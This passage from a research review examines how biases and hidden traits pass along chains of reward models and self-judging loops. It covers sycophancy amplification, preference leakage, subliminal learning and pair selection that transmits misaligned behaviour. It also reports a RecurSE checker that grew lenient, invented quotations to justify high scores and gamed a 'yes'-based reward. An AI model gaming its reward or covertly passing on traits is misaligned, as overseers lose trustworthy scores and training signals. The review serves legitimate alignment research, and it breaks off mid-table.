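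The reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of the test pairs. As in the earlier example about length, a count of winners can't establish that the apparent amplification from 65.5% is real. The results for jargon and vagueness are stronger evidence of a problem because the models and the people often chose different answers in those tests.

Once researchers have identified a bias, they can train against it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the biased feature, added it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people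 did and the new pairs made them choose such answers even less often.

Other tests show more sycophancy in reward models. Fein and colleagues report that all five of their reward models had a statistically significant tendency to agree with users, although it was much weaker in the four newer models than in the old DeBERTa-based one.

### When a small bias toward agreement grows

Sycophancy often increases when developers train a policy on preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this should happen. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake.

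They start from the earlier formula for the best possible policy, in which an answer's original probability is weighted by exp(t × r), where r is its score and t = 1/β is the strength of optimisation. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is their original share, m₁ is the average of exp(t × r) among agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average among correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy grows when m₁ is larger than m₀.

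Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that learns this preference exactly scores agreeing answers 0.41 points higher. If the policy agrees 20% of the time before training, training raises this to 27% at t = 1 and 56% at t = 4. At t = 4 the policy therefore agrees more than half the time, although the annotators' bias was fairly small and the reward model represented it perfectly.

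The effect also depends on the original policy. If that policy agrees only 1% of the time, the same bias raises this to just 5% at t = 4. A policy that is confident of the facts produces very few sycophantic answers for training to reinforce.

Training doesn't always increase agreement, even when annotators choose agreeing answers in most comparisons. When optimisation is weak, agreement increases only if agreeing answers have the higher average score. Suppose nine out of ten corrections are dull and score 0, the tenth is excellent and scores 5, and every agreeing answer scores 0.41. Annotators would choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the corrections have an average score of 0.5, so training reduces agreement.

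These results suggest two ways a chain could make sycophancy worse, although Shapira and colleagues study only a single reward model. If hard labels sharpen the 60% preference to 98%, the policy in the first example goes from 20% agreement to 92% at t = 1, instead of 27%. Hard labels also don't record how much better the excellent correction is. The student learns only that agreeing answers beat nine corrections out of ten, so agreeing answers can end up with the higher average score. Weak optimisation would then increase agreement, whereas optimising against the teacher's own scores would have reduced it. Neither change would happen if R2 learned soft labels perfectly.

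To measure how often reward models favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they then used best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. So researchers can use the direction of a reward model's bias to predict the effect of optimisation before training a policy.

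### Replacing annotators with judges

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy comes from annotators' preferences, and that this supports using feedback from models or written rules. But model judges can reintroduce the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

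*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that picked up a judge's bias towards sycophancy from its labels, despite the judge's written instructions. The paper's reward models add up weighted scores for named behaviours, so anyone can read off how much each behaviour counts. Researchers fitted one to preference labels from Google's Gemma, which had applied Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted model gave it a positive weight.

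In this design, a developer can correct the problem by forbidding positive weights for undesirable behaviours. An ordinary reward model has no list of behaviour weights to inspect, and even here the list covers only the behaviours its designers thought to include.

### Preference leakage

Judges can also favour a model because of where its training data came from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, then had the original three models judge the students against one another.

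The leakage score measures how much a judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the two judges' average of 50%. The leakage score averages this excess over both judges, each rating its own student.

With students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is not universal. The pattern was similar with a larger student built on Qwen. The score does not show which judge is right, because two judges may disagree for good reasons.

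Li and colleagues then varied how the Mistral students learned from GPT-4o and Gemini:

| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, to new prompts | 22.3% |
| The judge's preference labels on the student's own answers | 5.2% |
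| Four of the judge's answers, shown in the prompt without training | −2.7% |

The second and third rows involve two links, from the judge to a first student and from that student to a second. The judge's preferences lost little of their influence across both. The effect was much smaller in the fourth row, which is closer to a chain of reward models because only labels pass from the judge to the student. Methods such as RM-Distiller, which also trains the student to generate the teacher's answers, may transmit more than labels alone.

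Much of what leaked was style. The leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, and to 9.8% when distinctive formatting was removed. Yet the judges did no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained identifying information that asking the judges wouldn't have revealed.

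Developers testing a chain may mistake shared preferences for agreement with people if they check R3 against a judge related to R1's teacher. Li and colleagues found less leakage with a different model from the same series (8.9%) and even less with one from an older series (2.8%). A more distant judge is therefore safer, and human labels avoid the problem.

### Traits with no visible trace

A classifier can find style in the text, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a form of transfer that is much harder to detect, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team told a language model in its system prompt (its standing instructions) that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted of numbers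 in the right format. They then trained a copy of the original model on those outputs, without the system prompt, and it often named owls as its favourite animal.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to write the same numbers shifts its activations in nearly the same direction, which also represents "owl" in a model with the same internals.

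Blank and colleagues tested this by reversing the shift in trained students, which removed more than half of the acquired preference. They also found that for four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the direction to a model didn't change its stated preferences. Students didn't acquire those preferences through number sequences either. Different models represent concepts in different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

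The training method, as well as the data, affects whether a student picks up a trait. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student that could change all its weights named the cat its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) did so 87% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had argued that the effect depends entirely on LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that full training can also transfer the trait, but needs far more data.

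Penalising large weight changes also strengthened transfer, as did training on more distinct examples. A developer who uses such a penalty to keep a student close to its base model, hoping to stop it from picking up its teacher's quirks, could therefore make the problem worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple changes to a model, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the data than many small adjustments to numbers.

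Hidden traits don't seem to build up over several generations of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) repeats subliminal learning along a chain of models, each learning from the one before. The seven traits studied usually weakened or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

### Hidden traits in ordinary preference data

In these experiments the teacher writes the training text, but in a chain of reward models it usually only labels or selects text from elsewhere. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection alone can be enough to pass on a hidden trait.

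They start with an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt s that describes a trait. For each pair, they calculate

w = [log P(chosen | s) − log P(rejected | s)] − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)]

where P is the probability that a teacher model would write the answer, with or without the system prompt. A high w means that the trait makes the chosen answer relatively more likely. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs, with their original labels, and train a student on them by DPO.

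In one case, the system prompt told the teacher to respond in Spanish. The dataset contained no Spanish, but the student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that almost every pair has a tiny positive or negative correlation with any given trait. In a random sample these correlations mostly cancel out, but if selection keeps only the positive ones, they add up, and thousands of them can change a model's behaviour.

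These effects passed to students from other model families, unlike traits carried by number sequences. They can also involve more serious traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 pairs from a collection of 740,000 to transmit either sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. In both cases, training on the selected pairs produced a stronger trait than training on a random subset.

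Reward models also select data in real chains, as ArmoRM did for the Skywork collection, but nobody chose those pairs to transmit a hidden trait. A quality filter would favour an unrelated trait only if the trait and quality happened to be correlated in the filtering model.

### A biased judge and lists of numbers

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's choices can transmit a trait when the student writes all the text. Both were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student had no special instructions and wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge's system prompt told it to love cats, lions or pandas.

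The researchers scored each list by how much more likely the judge was to write it with the animal prompt than with a neutral one, instead of using a written verdict. The highest-scoring list became the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected one. They then trained the student either with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred lists or with DPO on both lists in each pair.

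For comparison, they trained a second student with the preferred and rejected lists swapped. The total effect is the difference between the two students' preferences for the animal in multiple-choice questions. A positive number means the labels moved the students in the expected direction.

In a second round, each trained student wrote new lists, the same judge labelled them, and the researchers trained the student again:

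| Animal | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that transmitted traits strengthen over repeated rounds holds for supervised fine-tuning, but with DPO the total effect fell for all three animals. The DPO results are more relevant to reward models because DPO, unlike supervised fine-tuning, uses the pairs as preference labels. The same biased judge supplied the labels in both rounds, so the result doesn't show whether a student would pass the trait on.

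Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as one bit per sample, but it can be larger. The judge decides which two of the five lists form a pair and which one wins. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst list from five, so each prompt can carry up to 4.3 bits.

The researchers also tried a more realistic judge, which saw two lists and named the one it preferred. They counted how often the student trained on its choices favoured the animal more than the student trained on the reversed choices, which would be about half the time if the labels carried no trait. With a judge biased only by its system prompt, the figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the labels pushed the students away from the animal. A judge trained to have the bias did better for lions and pandas (84% and 62% when it also had the system prompt) but not for cats (2%). The clear results therefore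 depend on access to the judge's internal probabilities.

### Traits that pass through scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the experiment was artificial in another way. Subtracting the neutral judge's probabilities removes almost everything a biased judge shares with an unbiased one, which leaves the trait unusually exposed. They tested whether a student that learned from the judge's full score would still pick up the trait.

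The students were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, which wrote lists of numbers or invented words. They were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists, the judge scored them, and training made the lists with above-average scores more likely. The score was the log probability that the judge would have written the same list. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that preferred one animal because of its system prompt or earlier training.

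Training changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi ran each experiment in pairs. Both students had the same starting weights and prompts, but their judges preferred different animals, such as sloths and lemurs. The difference between the two students shows the effect of the judge's preference.

The researchers tested 48 set-ups, combining two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two set-ups because too few of the student's lists followed the rules. The trait passed to the student in 17 of the other 46 at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which means about one in 20 positive results should be due to chance. One more set-up narrowly missed that threshold. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

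The effects were small. A typical shift of 0.035 means the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the paired students. When the researchers sampled answers in 12 set-ups, the students' choices shifted in only two, and this result was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

In two set-ups, Kim and Choi showed that the trait passed through the difference between the two judges' scores. When they replaced each judge's score with the average of both, which removed only that difference, the students changed as much as before but no longer picked up the trait.

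### Four stages of transfer

Kim and Choi explain their mixed results by dividing the process into four stages, each of which can fail. In one stage, emission, the judge's preference affects its scores. The judges of invented words tended to favour words that shared letters with their animal's name, and the judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller numbers. Replacing "You love" with "You hate" in the system prompt did not remove most of the preference for number size, so much of that preference came from having the animal's name in the prompt, whatever attitude the prompt expressed.

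Absorption depends on whether the judge favours lists that would move the student toward the animal. For a single training step, the student's preference changes by approximately

η × Σ A(c) × k(c)

where η is the learning rate, A(c) is the score of list c relative to the other attempts, and k(c) measures how much more likely the list becomes when the student's preference moves toward the animal. If the lists that one judge scores higher than the other tend to have a high k, the trait begins to pass. If they have a low k, the student moves the other way.

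Transfer happens as these steps accumulate over training. It can stall or reverse, because both k and the student's lists change as the student learns. In the last stage, behaviour, the shift reaches the student's answers. In one set-up, the names' probabilities shifted twice as far as in another, but the answers didn't change. The shift had missed the capitalised singular form of the name, which direct answers use.

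The stages also show what happened when the judge came from the other model family:

| Stage | Judge with the student's own base model | Judge from the other model family |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | In 45 of 46 set-ups | In 45 of 46 set-ups |
| Absorption | Varied, with more transfer on average where it was stronger | The trait affected the scores of different lists |
| Transfer | In 17 of 46 set-ups, with one near miss | None detected |
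| Behaviour | Sampled answers moved in 2 of 12 set-ups, which could be chance | No more changes than expected by chance |

The judges from the other family had the preference, and it affected their scores, but those scores didn't favour the lists that would have shifted this student towards it. Kim and Choi also tried two 8-billion-parameter judges, one of them from the student's own family, in eight set-ups where the trait had passed before. Again, they detected no transfer. Belonging to the same family may therefore not be enough, and the judge and student may have to be very closely related.

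The same process can also pass on less benign traits. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and these judges again scored only invented words and numbers. By the end of training, the student had picked up the judge's preference in four of 12 set-ups and had moved away from it in two others. The students' implied choices about their own manner shifted toward the judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

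### Would a reward model pick up hidden traits?

The students in these experiments were all policies, not reward models. We can therefore only infer whether hidden traits would pass along a chain of reward models, and there are good reasons to expect either result.

Training a reward model on another's labels has much in common with the experiments on hidden trait transfer. A student reward model often shares its base model with its teacher. Magistrali and colleagues found their largest effects with DPO, whose loss resembles the one used to train reward models. They also built their pairs from the best and worst of five answers, as in the Magpie data. Hard labels might not stop a trait from passing to the student. Kim and Choi replaced the scores with fixed values that kept only their order, and found no detectable change in transfer in the two set-ups they tested.

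A larger set of labels could help a trait pass from one reward model to another. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues found that transfer was stronger with more distinct examples, and a reward model can cheaply label millions of pairs. They also found that low-rank adaptation, which Christian and colleagues used to train their reward models, strengthened transfer.

On the other hand, the judges that transmitted traits most reliably scored an answer by how likely they were to write it. A reward model's score comes from a separate output layer, so an obscure leaning in the underlying language model may hardly affect it, in which case the trait would not reach the labels. The closest comparison is the judge that named the list it preferred, which gave weak and inconsistent results.

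Absorption may also fail. R1 and R2 normally have separate output layers, so even with the same base model, a change that raises a score in one may not raise it in the other. Developers also sometimes switch base models between links, and Kim and Choi's results suggest that this would stop most hidden traits from passing through. Aden-Ali and colleagues' pairs did work across model families, but the researchers had selected them for that purpose.

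Real preference data also contain far stronger signals than lists of numbers do. If R1 scores flattering responses higher, many of its labels will openly reward flattery, and R2 can learn this preference regardless of its base model. Most traits that developers worry about probably pass mainly through such visible signals. Hidden signals would matter mainly when developers had removed every pair that openly tests a trait and assumed that this had removed the trait.

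Researchers could settle much of this by training one R1 on ordinary preference pairs and another on the same pairs plus some that reward any mention of owls. Both would then label the same pairs of number lists, and each set of labels would train a separate R2. The researchers could use exhaustive token search, which Christian and colleagues used to rank every one-word answer, to see whether the second R2 scored "owl" higher than the first. Comparing the two R2s would cancel out the values they inherit from their shared base model.

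Repeating the experiment with an R2 built on a different base model would show whether changing the base model blocks the trait. If it does, developers would have a simple defence against hidden traits, but R2 would inherit the new base model's values.

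## Loops in which a judge learns from its own verdicts

A developer can also build a chain out of a single model. The model judges some answers and trains on its verdicts, then the updated version judges more answers and trains on those verdicts, and so on. Every version has the same base model, so no other model's labels can offset its biases.

Most of the loops described here use human labels only at the start, or only to decide when to stop, unlike the self-training by He and colleagues, which kept human labels in every round. In most of these loops, each version also starts from the previous version's weights, so a preference that no label tests stays roughly where the last version left it. In a chain of separate reward models, that preference would fall back to the new student's prior.

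### How a loop can improve without new information

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a very simple loop, in which a language model writes answers and its reward for each answer is the log probability it gave that answer. Training adds the difference between two answers' rewards to their existing log odds. The log odds therefore double in each round:

log(P₂(A) / P₂(B)) = 2 × log(P₁(A) / P₁(B))

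Each round increases the share of whichever answer the model already writes more often. If the model initially writes answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, A's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

Such a loop can still improve the model's answers. Suppose ten prompts each have one good answer and one bad one. The model writes the good answer 60% of the time on seven prompts and 40% of the time on the other three, so 54% of its answers are good. After many rounds, it always writes the good answer on the seven prompts and the bad answer on the other three, so 70% of its answers are good. This gain of 16 percentage points required no new information about what people want, and further rounds cannot add to it.

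The loops researchers have built mostly feed back written judgements instead of probabilities, so they don't follow this formula exactly. A model may also have learned information that helps it judge an answer but that it doesn't use when writing one.

### Three loops from 2024

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judgements, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5, and the researchers trained it by DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. They did this twice, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

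On held-out human rankings, the model ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time before it was trained on human-ranked judging examples and 78.7% after. One round of the loop raised this to 80.4%, and a second raised it to 81.7%. The human-ranked examples therefore contributed more than four times as much as the loop. The loop's pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general.

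Its answers also more than doubled in length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the judge's preference for long answers, and counters it by choosing a shorter answer when scores are close. The paper also tries to train the judging itself by giving the model, this time Llama 3 8B, a third role as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The researchers ran four rounds of training, but trained the judge only in the first two.

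The meta-judge quickly developed a bias towards higher scores. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from very good ones. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the loop, then 57.7%, 66.6%, 63.4% and 63.0% after successive rounds. The test had only 190 prompts, so some of this movement could be chance. Over the same period, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. A developer who relied on GPT-4's verdicts would have seen steady progress, although the judge ended up agreeing with people no more often than at the start.

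In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) set the winner of each pair of answers before the judge saw it. For each prompt, a language model wrote a normal answer, then changed the prompt slightly and answered the changed version. The second answer counted as worse because it answered a different question. The judge, Llama 3 70B, wrote up to 15 judgements of each pair, and the researchers kept one that picked the answer to the original prompt. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the kept judgements. They repeated this for five rounds, the first of which used another model's judgements.

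The judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3, with nearly two thirds of that gain in the first round. Its accuracy on human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, but its agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench conversations rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Labels made this way favor responses that answer the user's question, so a judge is unlikely to learn much from them about contested preferences.

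| Loop | What it fed back | Rounds | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Scores for the model's own answers | 2 | 78.7% to 81.7% |
| Meta-rewarding | The same, plus comparisons of its own judgements in the first two rounds | 4 | 63.2% to 63.0%, with a peak of 66.6% |
| Self-taught | Judgements that picked the answer built to be better | 5 | 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2 |

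### Softer labels when two versions disagree

A self-rewarding model must name a winner even when two answers are equally good, and then trains on that choice as if it were certain. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argue that this overconfidence lets errors accumulate, especially in models with around 7 billion parameters. Their method has the current model and the previous version rank the same answers. If C measures how consistent the two rankings are, the loss is

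C × (loss if the current model's label is right) + (1 − C) × (loss if the opposite label is right)

This is the usual loss for a soft label that gives one answer weight C and the other 1 − C, so a C of 0.5 favours neither answer.

In experiments, the method made the rewards more consistent between rounds and improved the models' answers. The paper also proves that a basic version of the loop converges, but the proof doesn't show that it converges on what people prefer.

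The method can only detect errors where the two versions differ. If both favour longer answers, their rankings will agree and the labels will pass on the bias at nearly full strength. The soft labels also don't represent disagreement among people. When annotators split 60 to 40, two versions of one model may both choose the majority's answer every time.

### RecurSE

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a loop in which no human label enters the reward. The judge reads a prompt, an answer and a list of criteria. It reasons about each criterion and writes "yes" or "no" for whether the answer meets it. A copy of the judge then reads this reasoning and scores it from 0 (all verdicts wrong and badly explained) to 4 (all verdicts correct and clearly explained).

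The judge makes eight attempts at each item, and training makes the attempts that score above average more likely. After every training step, the copy that checks the judge receives the judge's new weights, so the two change together.

Human labels were used only to choose which saved version of the judge to keep. For this, the researchers had 100 prompts with two or three difficult criteria each. A language model drafted the correct verdicts and people checked them. The researchers chose the version with the highest value of

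V = (A + 2 × (1 − e)) / 3

where A is the judge's accuracy on the difficult criteria and e is the copy's average scoring error as a fraction of the four-point scale. The copy's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two attempts' scores, and both scores can be wrong.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the model they studied most closely, V was highest at step 130 of 200:

| Test | Start | Step 130 (chosen) | Step 200 |
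|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria, labels checked by people | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria for the same prompts, labels from language models | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers, labels from physicians | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the preferred answer of two | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Professional tasks, criteria from experts | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

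All six measures improved up to step 130. After that, accuracy on the difficult criteria kept rising while the other five measures fell, three of them below their starting values. If the researchers had chosen a version by that accuracy alone, they would have picked step 180, where the judge beat the original model on only two of the four tests outside the validation prompts.

The copy's scoring got worse over the same period. Its average error on the four-point scale fell from 1.64 to 1.03 by step 130, then rose to 1.32. Late in training it often gave 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning, and it sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. This resembles the growing preference for high scores in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

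The late decline was much smaller in the other two models. The correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.521 to 0.548 for Qwen3.6-27B and stayed there. For a small Gemma model, it rose from 0.442 to 0.466 and ended at 0.463. Qwen3.6-27B trained for only 75 steps, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, so its correlation might have declined more in a longer run. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of improvement is inherently limited, but the clearest evidence comes from one model.

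### A reward that rose without better judging

In an earlier design, the copy also answered "yes" or "no" to whether the judge had assessed each criterion correctly, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but the judge's accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.0%.

The judge had become readier to write "yes", and the share of "yes" among its verdicts rose from 73.0% to 79.1%. The copy had the same weights and used the same words, so it became readier to write "yes" too, and every "yes" from the copy raised the reward. Liu and colleagues write the reward as

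S = aU + bB + noise

where U is the quality of the reasoning, B is the tendency to write "yes", and a and b measure how much each one affects the reward. Training can raise S through either term, and here it did so mainly through B.

Changing the copy's output to a single score from 0 to 4 largely removed this shortcut. The reward then rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7%, while the share of "yes" verdicts hardly changed. (The accuracies in this comparison are higher than those in the table, so the researchers apparently calculated them differently.)

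In ordinary overoptimisation, a policy exploits the errors of a fixed reward model. Here the scoring became more lenient as the judge trained. Developers could miss this in any loop where one set of weights produces both the verdicts and the reward, because a rising reward looks like progress.

### Other checkers, and distillation from a teacher

The researchers also trained the 9-billion-parameter judge with other sources of reward, and by distillation from stronger models. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the best version and the second for the end of training:

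| What the judge learned from | Difficult criteria | Preferred answer of two | Physicians' labels | Correlation with ratings of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from a copy updated at every step | 73.7%, 75.9% | 79.1%, 77.8% | 85.9%, 82.9% | 0.441, 0.345 |
| Scores from a fixed copy of the original model | 62.7%, 61.3% | 76.5%, 77.8% | 85.0%, 76.0% | 0.442, 0.454 |
| Scores from a fixed model with 27 billion parameters | 73.1%, 72.4% | 79.9%, 79.4% | 79.8%, 79.7% | 0.471, 0.459 |
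| Agreement with the majority of its own attempts | 65.3%, 56.5% | 73.1%, 73.0% | 82.5%, 83.5% | 0.447, 0.435 |
| 6,400 judgements written by four teacher models | 64.2% | 76.2% | 81.0% | 0.329 |
| About 17,000 such judgements | 70.2% | 77.1% | 83.5% | 0.394 |

The selected version of the loop's judge beat the distilled judges on every test. Liu and colleagues explain that a judge learns most from borderline cases. A fixed set of examples becomes too easy as the student improves, whereas a judge that trains on its own attempts keeps producing borderline cases. However, the comparison doesn't establish that a judge learns more from itself than from a teacher, because the two approaches differed in other ways. The loop used reinforcement learning, while the distilled judges learned by imitation. The researchers also used human-checked labels to pick the loop's best version but reported only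 the end point for distillation.

The results are mixed on the researchers' further claim that the judge and its checker must improve together. The fixed 27-billion-parameter checker produced a judge that matched human ratings of summaries better than the loop's judge did, and this match barely declined by the end. That fits the finding by Wu, Zhou and Su that a student of a stable teacher doesn't collapse. But when the checker was a fixed copy of the original model, agreement with physicians fell from 85.0% to 76.0%.

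The judge's gain in skill also carried over to another model trained on its labels. The researchers used the improved 9-billion-parameter judge to label preference pairs and trained Qwen3.6-27B on them by DPO. This raised the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 80.9% to 81.5%, while training on the original judge's labels lowered it to 79.0%.

### When the policy changes between rounds

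In a loop that also trains a policy, the judge soon has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studies this on a small scale, with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled the pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used it to train the policy.

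With suitable choices, the reward models came closer to the gold model in each round. Most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The researchers compared several ways to carry information forward:

- **Preference data.** Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the newest data was worse, as was sampling from all rounds to keep the total constant. Even so, both were far better than a single round, in which the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.
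- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far was no better overall than using the newest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data.
- **Policy.** Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was the most reliable option. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second and never recovered.

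Pooling the data also gave the last reward model four times as many labels as the newest round alone, so the advantage of pooling may come mostly from having more labels. Sampling the same number of labels from all rounds was only slightly better than using the newest data.

The gold model's fresh labels could correct whatever the latest policy had learned to exploit. A self-rewarding loop has no such correction, because its policy learns to write what the previous version scored highly, and a close descendant of that version then scores the new answers.

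### Judges trained on older models' answers

Judges can also fall behind when other developers release better models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using difficult mathematics problems with known answers. They sorted nine language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model.

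In one study, three language models were trained as judges, using three methods for each. All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers. Part of the drop came from outdated training data, since judges trained on the stronger models' newer answers did better on the same test pairs in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

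Updated judges lost little accuracy on older answers. Judges trained only on newer answers did almost as well on the older ones as judges trained on the older ones, and some did better. Training a judge first on older answers and then on newer ones also worked, and for two of the three models it did nearly as well as training a new judge on the newer answers.

In a chain, R1 might learn from people's verdicts on one generation of answers and then label the next generation, whose mistakes it is worse at spotting. R2 would learn from those less accurate labels and then label an even later generation. Singh and colleagues tested only correctness, and a judge's preference for cautious answers over blunt ones might transfer to newer answers better or worse than its ability to find a mistake in a proof.

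### Skill without a measure of values

In the loops that declined after early gains, the model being trained helped set its own reward. Meta-rewarding peaked in its second round, and the smaller Qwen judge in RecurSE peaked about two thirds of the way through training. The self-taught judge, whose labels came from how the pairs were built, levelled off without a clear decline. Self-rewarding was still improving when the experiment ended after two rounds. These experiments used different models and tests, so the pattern is only suggestive.

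Almost all of the tests measure skill, such as whether a judge can find the correct answer, apply a criterion or agree with people about general quality. None of these studies tracked whether a judge came to favour individual freedom over family ties, for example, or what happened to the views of a minority of annotators. The nearest evidence is about style and leniency, where judges' preference for long answers and tendency to give high scores grew within a few rounds.

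RecurSE may also leave less room for values to change than a loop in which the judge rates overall quality. Its criteria stay fixed and contain most of the decisions about what matters, so the judge decides only whether an answer meets them. The judge could still become more lenient about some criteria than others. To check for this, researchers could have every saved version of the judge assess the same answers to contested questions, then compare its verdicts on each criterion with those of the people whose views it should represent.

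## What keeps a chain close to the human annotations

RecurSE used human-checked labels only to choose which version of the judge to keep. A developer can also add human labels to the training data at every link. A small extension of the Gaussian example shows how much this could help.

### A share of human labels at every link

Suppose the annotators' average preference on some question is H, and the base model's prior mean is P. At each link, a share a of the labels comes from people and the rest from the previous reward model. The student gives weight w to its labels and 1 − w to its prior:

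new preference = w × [a × H + (1 − a) × previous preference] + (1 − w) × P

After many links the preference stops changing, at

[w × a × H + (1 − w) × P] / [1 − w × (1 − a)]

The table shows how much weight the annotators' preference has when w is 0.9, with the rest going to the prior. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured w or P along a real chain of reward models.

| Human share of labels after R1 | Weight on the annotators in R3 | In R10 | In the long run |
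|---|---|---|---|
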